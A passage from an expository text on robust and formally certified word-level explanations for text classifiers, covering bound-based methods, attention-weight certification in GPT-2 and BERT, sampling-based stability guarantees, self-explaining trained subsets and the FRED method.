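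The words in a robust explanation can also depend on the perturbation set, not just on the original prediction. La Malfa and colleagues found seemingly irrelevant words, such as *film* and *and*, in the explanations of weaker models, and regarded them as signs of the models' shortcomings. They may be right, but a word can also enter an explanation because of its allowed replacements. *Moving* is in the explanation of the invented review because its allowed replacement is *sentimental*. If the replacement were *touching*, which has almost the same value as *moving*, then *moving* would no longer need to be held fixed, even though the classifier and the text would be unchanged.

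The sentiment-trained embeddings add to this, because a word's neighbours don't necessarily share its meaning. A guarantee for those neighbours may not cover a synonym that the embedding places far from the word.

### Formal guarantees for larger networks

One way to reduce the cost is to free many features at once. It is not safe to test each one separately and then free all that pass, because changes that are harmless alone can reverse the prediction together, as *sentimental* and *poor* do in the invented review. Boumazouza and colleagues solve this with a bound on the combined effect of a set of features *A*:

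$$\Phi(A) = \max_{i \ne c}\Big(\bar b^{\,i} + \sum_{j \in A} c_{i,j}\Big)$$

Here $\bar b^{\,i}$ is an upper limit on how far class *i* is ahead of the predicted class *c* at the original input, and is normally negative. The term $c_{i,j}$ is an upper limit on how much feature *j* can help class *i*. If Φ is zero or less, all the features in *A* can vary at the same time.

For the additive review, freeing *superb* and *weak* gives −2 + 0.5 + 1.0 = −0.5, so both can vary. Freeing *moving* as well raises the total to 1.1, which exceeds the limit. Freeing as many features as possible within that limit is a knapsack problem.

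In a real network, these limits come from linear bounds that overestimate how much the network's output can vary. The guarantee is still valid, but the explanation may be longer than the shortest possible one. Boumazouza and colleagues report that exact verifiers such as Marabou do not scale to large networks, and they claim the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, on small photographs. They did not test the method on text. It could in principle apply to text classifiers, because the bound needs only upper and lower limits for each input number, which a nearest-neighbour box provides.

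Transformers are harder to bound because attention multiplies quantities that all vary with the input. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tighten the bounds by using the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, the first two could both be 0.5. But the third is at least 0.2, so the first two add up to at most 0.8. Since the first is at least 0.5, the second cannot exceed 0.3, and the first is always larger than the second by at least 0.2.

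They used such bounds to certify which token an attention head attends to most. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, as detectors of repeated names, and both looked like detectors on unchanged inputs. On 60 prompts with ε = 0.0005, the bounds guaranteed one head's main target in every case and the other's in only 1.7% of cases.

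These certificates do not identify words that guarantee a prediction, and ε is too small to allow any change of token. In an experiment on a small BERT model, Zhang, Huang and colleagues replaced the ε-ball with a region spanned by five paraphrases. Two heads that had passed every test in the ball differed clearly in this region, so a guarantee for tiny changes may not cover the effects of rewording.

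The proof is also weaker for later layers, because the bounds come from exact formulas only in the first layer. After that, the researchers estimate part of the error by sampling and add a safety margin. For GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, each sample took about 2,700 seconds. The method certified 41.1% of cases, although up to 90.9% might be certifiable, based on a search for counterexamples.

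Other work makes narrower claims. *BlockCert* (2025) builds simplified versions of single transformer blocks and certifies their error on a given set of prompts. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check whether a circuit extracted from a transformer makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program on every input in a declared set. The paper explicitly does not aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end.

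### Replacing certainty with probability

Sampling scales much better than proof because it only requires running the model. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) mask every word outside the explanation, then reveal up to *r* of the masked words at random. The stability rate $\tau_r$ is the probability that the prediction stays the same.

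To estimate this rate within a margin *e*, with a chance of error of at most δ, they need

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2e^2}$$

samples. For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is 738 runs, whatever the size of the model or the length of the text. If every sample keeps the prediction, fewer are enough for a useful claim. After 299 successes in a row, one can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the possible additions change the prediction.

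A robust explanation would also have to cover the remaining 1%, which may include the one combination that an attacker would look for. The test also reveals words from the original text and never substitutes new ones, so it does not cover the changes that La Malfa and colleagues considered.

An earlier method by some of the same researchers gave a guarantee that holds with certainty. It averages the classifier's output over many randomly masked copies of the input, so the guarantee applies to the averaged classifier, not the original. If each word stays visible with a probability of 0.25, the guarantee covers at most two added words, and accuracy drops considerably.

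Jin, Xue and colleagues applied the sampling test to RoBERTa on tweets, using the top quarter of tokens from LIME, integrated gradients and other methods as explanations. Some methods had clearly higher stability rates than others on images, but the differences were less clear on RoBERTa. They did not test LRP or ACD, though the sampling test would work with either.

Bassan and colleagues train the model to provide sufficient words itself. Their network outputs a prediction and a subset of the input, and training minimises

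$$L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda L_{\text{faithfulness}} + \xi L_{\text{size}}$$

The second term penalises subsets that do not preserve the prediction when other content takes the place of the remaining words. The third penalises long subsets. On IMDb film reviews, a BERT model trained in this way gave these results, alongside Anchors on an ordinary BERT model:

| Method | Other words become | Share of words kept | Prediction preserved | Time |
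|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained subsets | Mask tokens | 29% | 98.1% | About 0.001 s |
| Trained subsets | Random tokens | 50% | 95.7% | About 0.001 s |
| Anchors | Mask tokens | 1.1% | 39.6% | 22 s |
| Anchors | Random tokens | 1.1% | 89.1% | 22 s |

The trained subsets are more reliable but far longer, and keeping more words makes a prediction easier to preserve. The percentages were measured on test examples and do not guarantee the result for an individual text. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Training exposes the model to partly masked texts, which reduces the problem of deletion tests giving a model inputs unlike those it was trained on. But the method produces a new model with its own explanations, so it cannot explain a classifier already in use.

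### FRED and another meaning of "robust"

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, introduce FRED, which looks for the smallest set of words whose removal substantially lowers the model's confidence. It creates about 3,000 altered copies of the text, changing each word with a probability of ½. The replacement is either a mask token or a random word of the same part of speech and, where possible, the opposite sentiment. For a set of words *c*, FRED calculates

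$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid \text{all words in } c \text{ have changed}]$$

By default, it selects the smallest set for which this drop is at least 15% of the average confidence. A single word's score is the drop for a set containing only that word.

With 3,000 copies, there is a 95% probability that at least one lacks every word in a given set of up to ten. On average, only about three copies lack all the words in a ten-word set. The estimates are averages over such copies, so they are much less reliable for long sets than for single words.

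Lopardo and colleagues prove that FRED behaves sensibly on simple models. On a linear classifier, it selects only words that support the prediction, starting with those that contribute most. If a classifier requires several particular words to be present, FRED selects the one that occurs least often, because removing it takes the fewest deletions. These proofs do not extend to the transformers in the experiments.

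With RoBERTa on IMDb reviews, keeping only the words FRED selected lowered confidence by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.35 for LIME. However, FRED kept more of the words (6.9% against 3.8%), which favours it on this test. An explanation took 48 seconds with FRED and 67 with LIME.

The "robust" in the paper's title refers to consistency across repeated runs, not to a guarantee about the prediction. Lopardo and colleagues run the method repeatedly on the same text and measure how much the selected words overlap, which captures the noise from random sampling. FRED scored 0.86 out of 1 on the RoBERTa reviews. Saliency, LRP and ACD do not sample, so they would produce the same explanation every time and score 1, including for the explanation that gives word 2 a zero in the two-word network.
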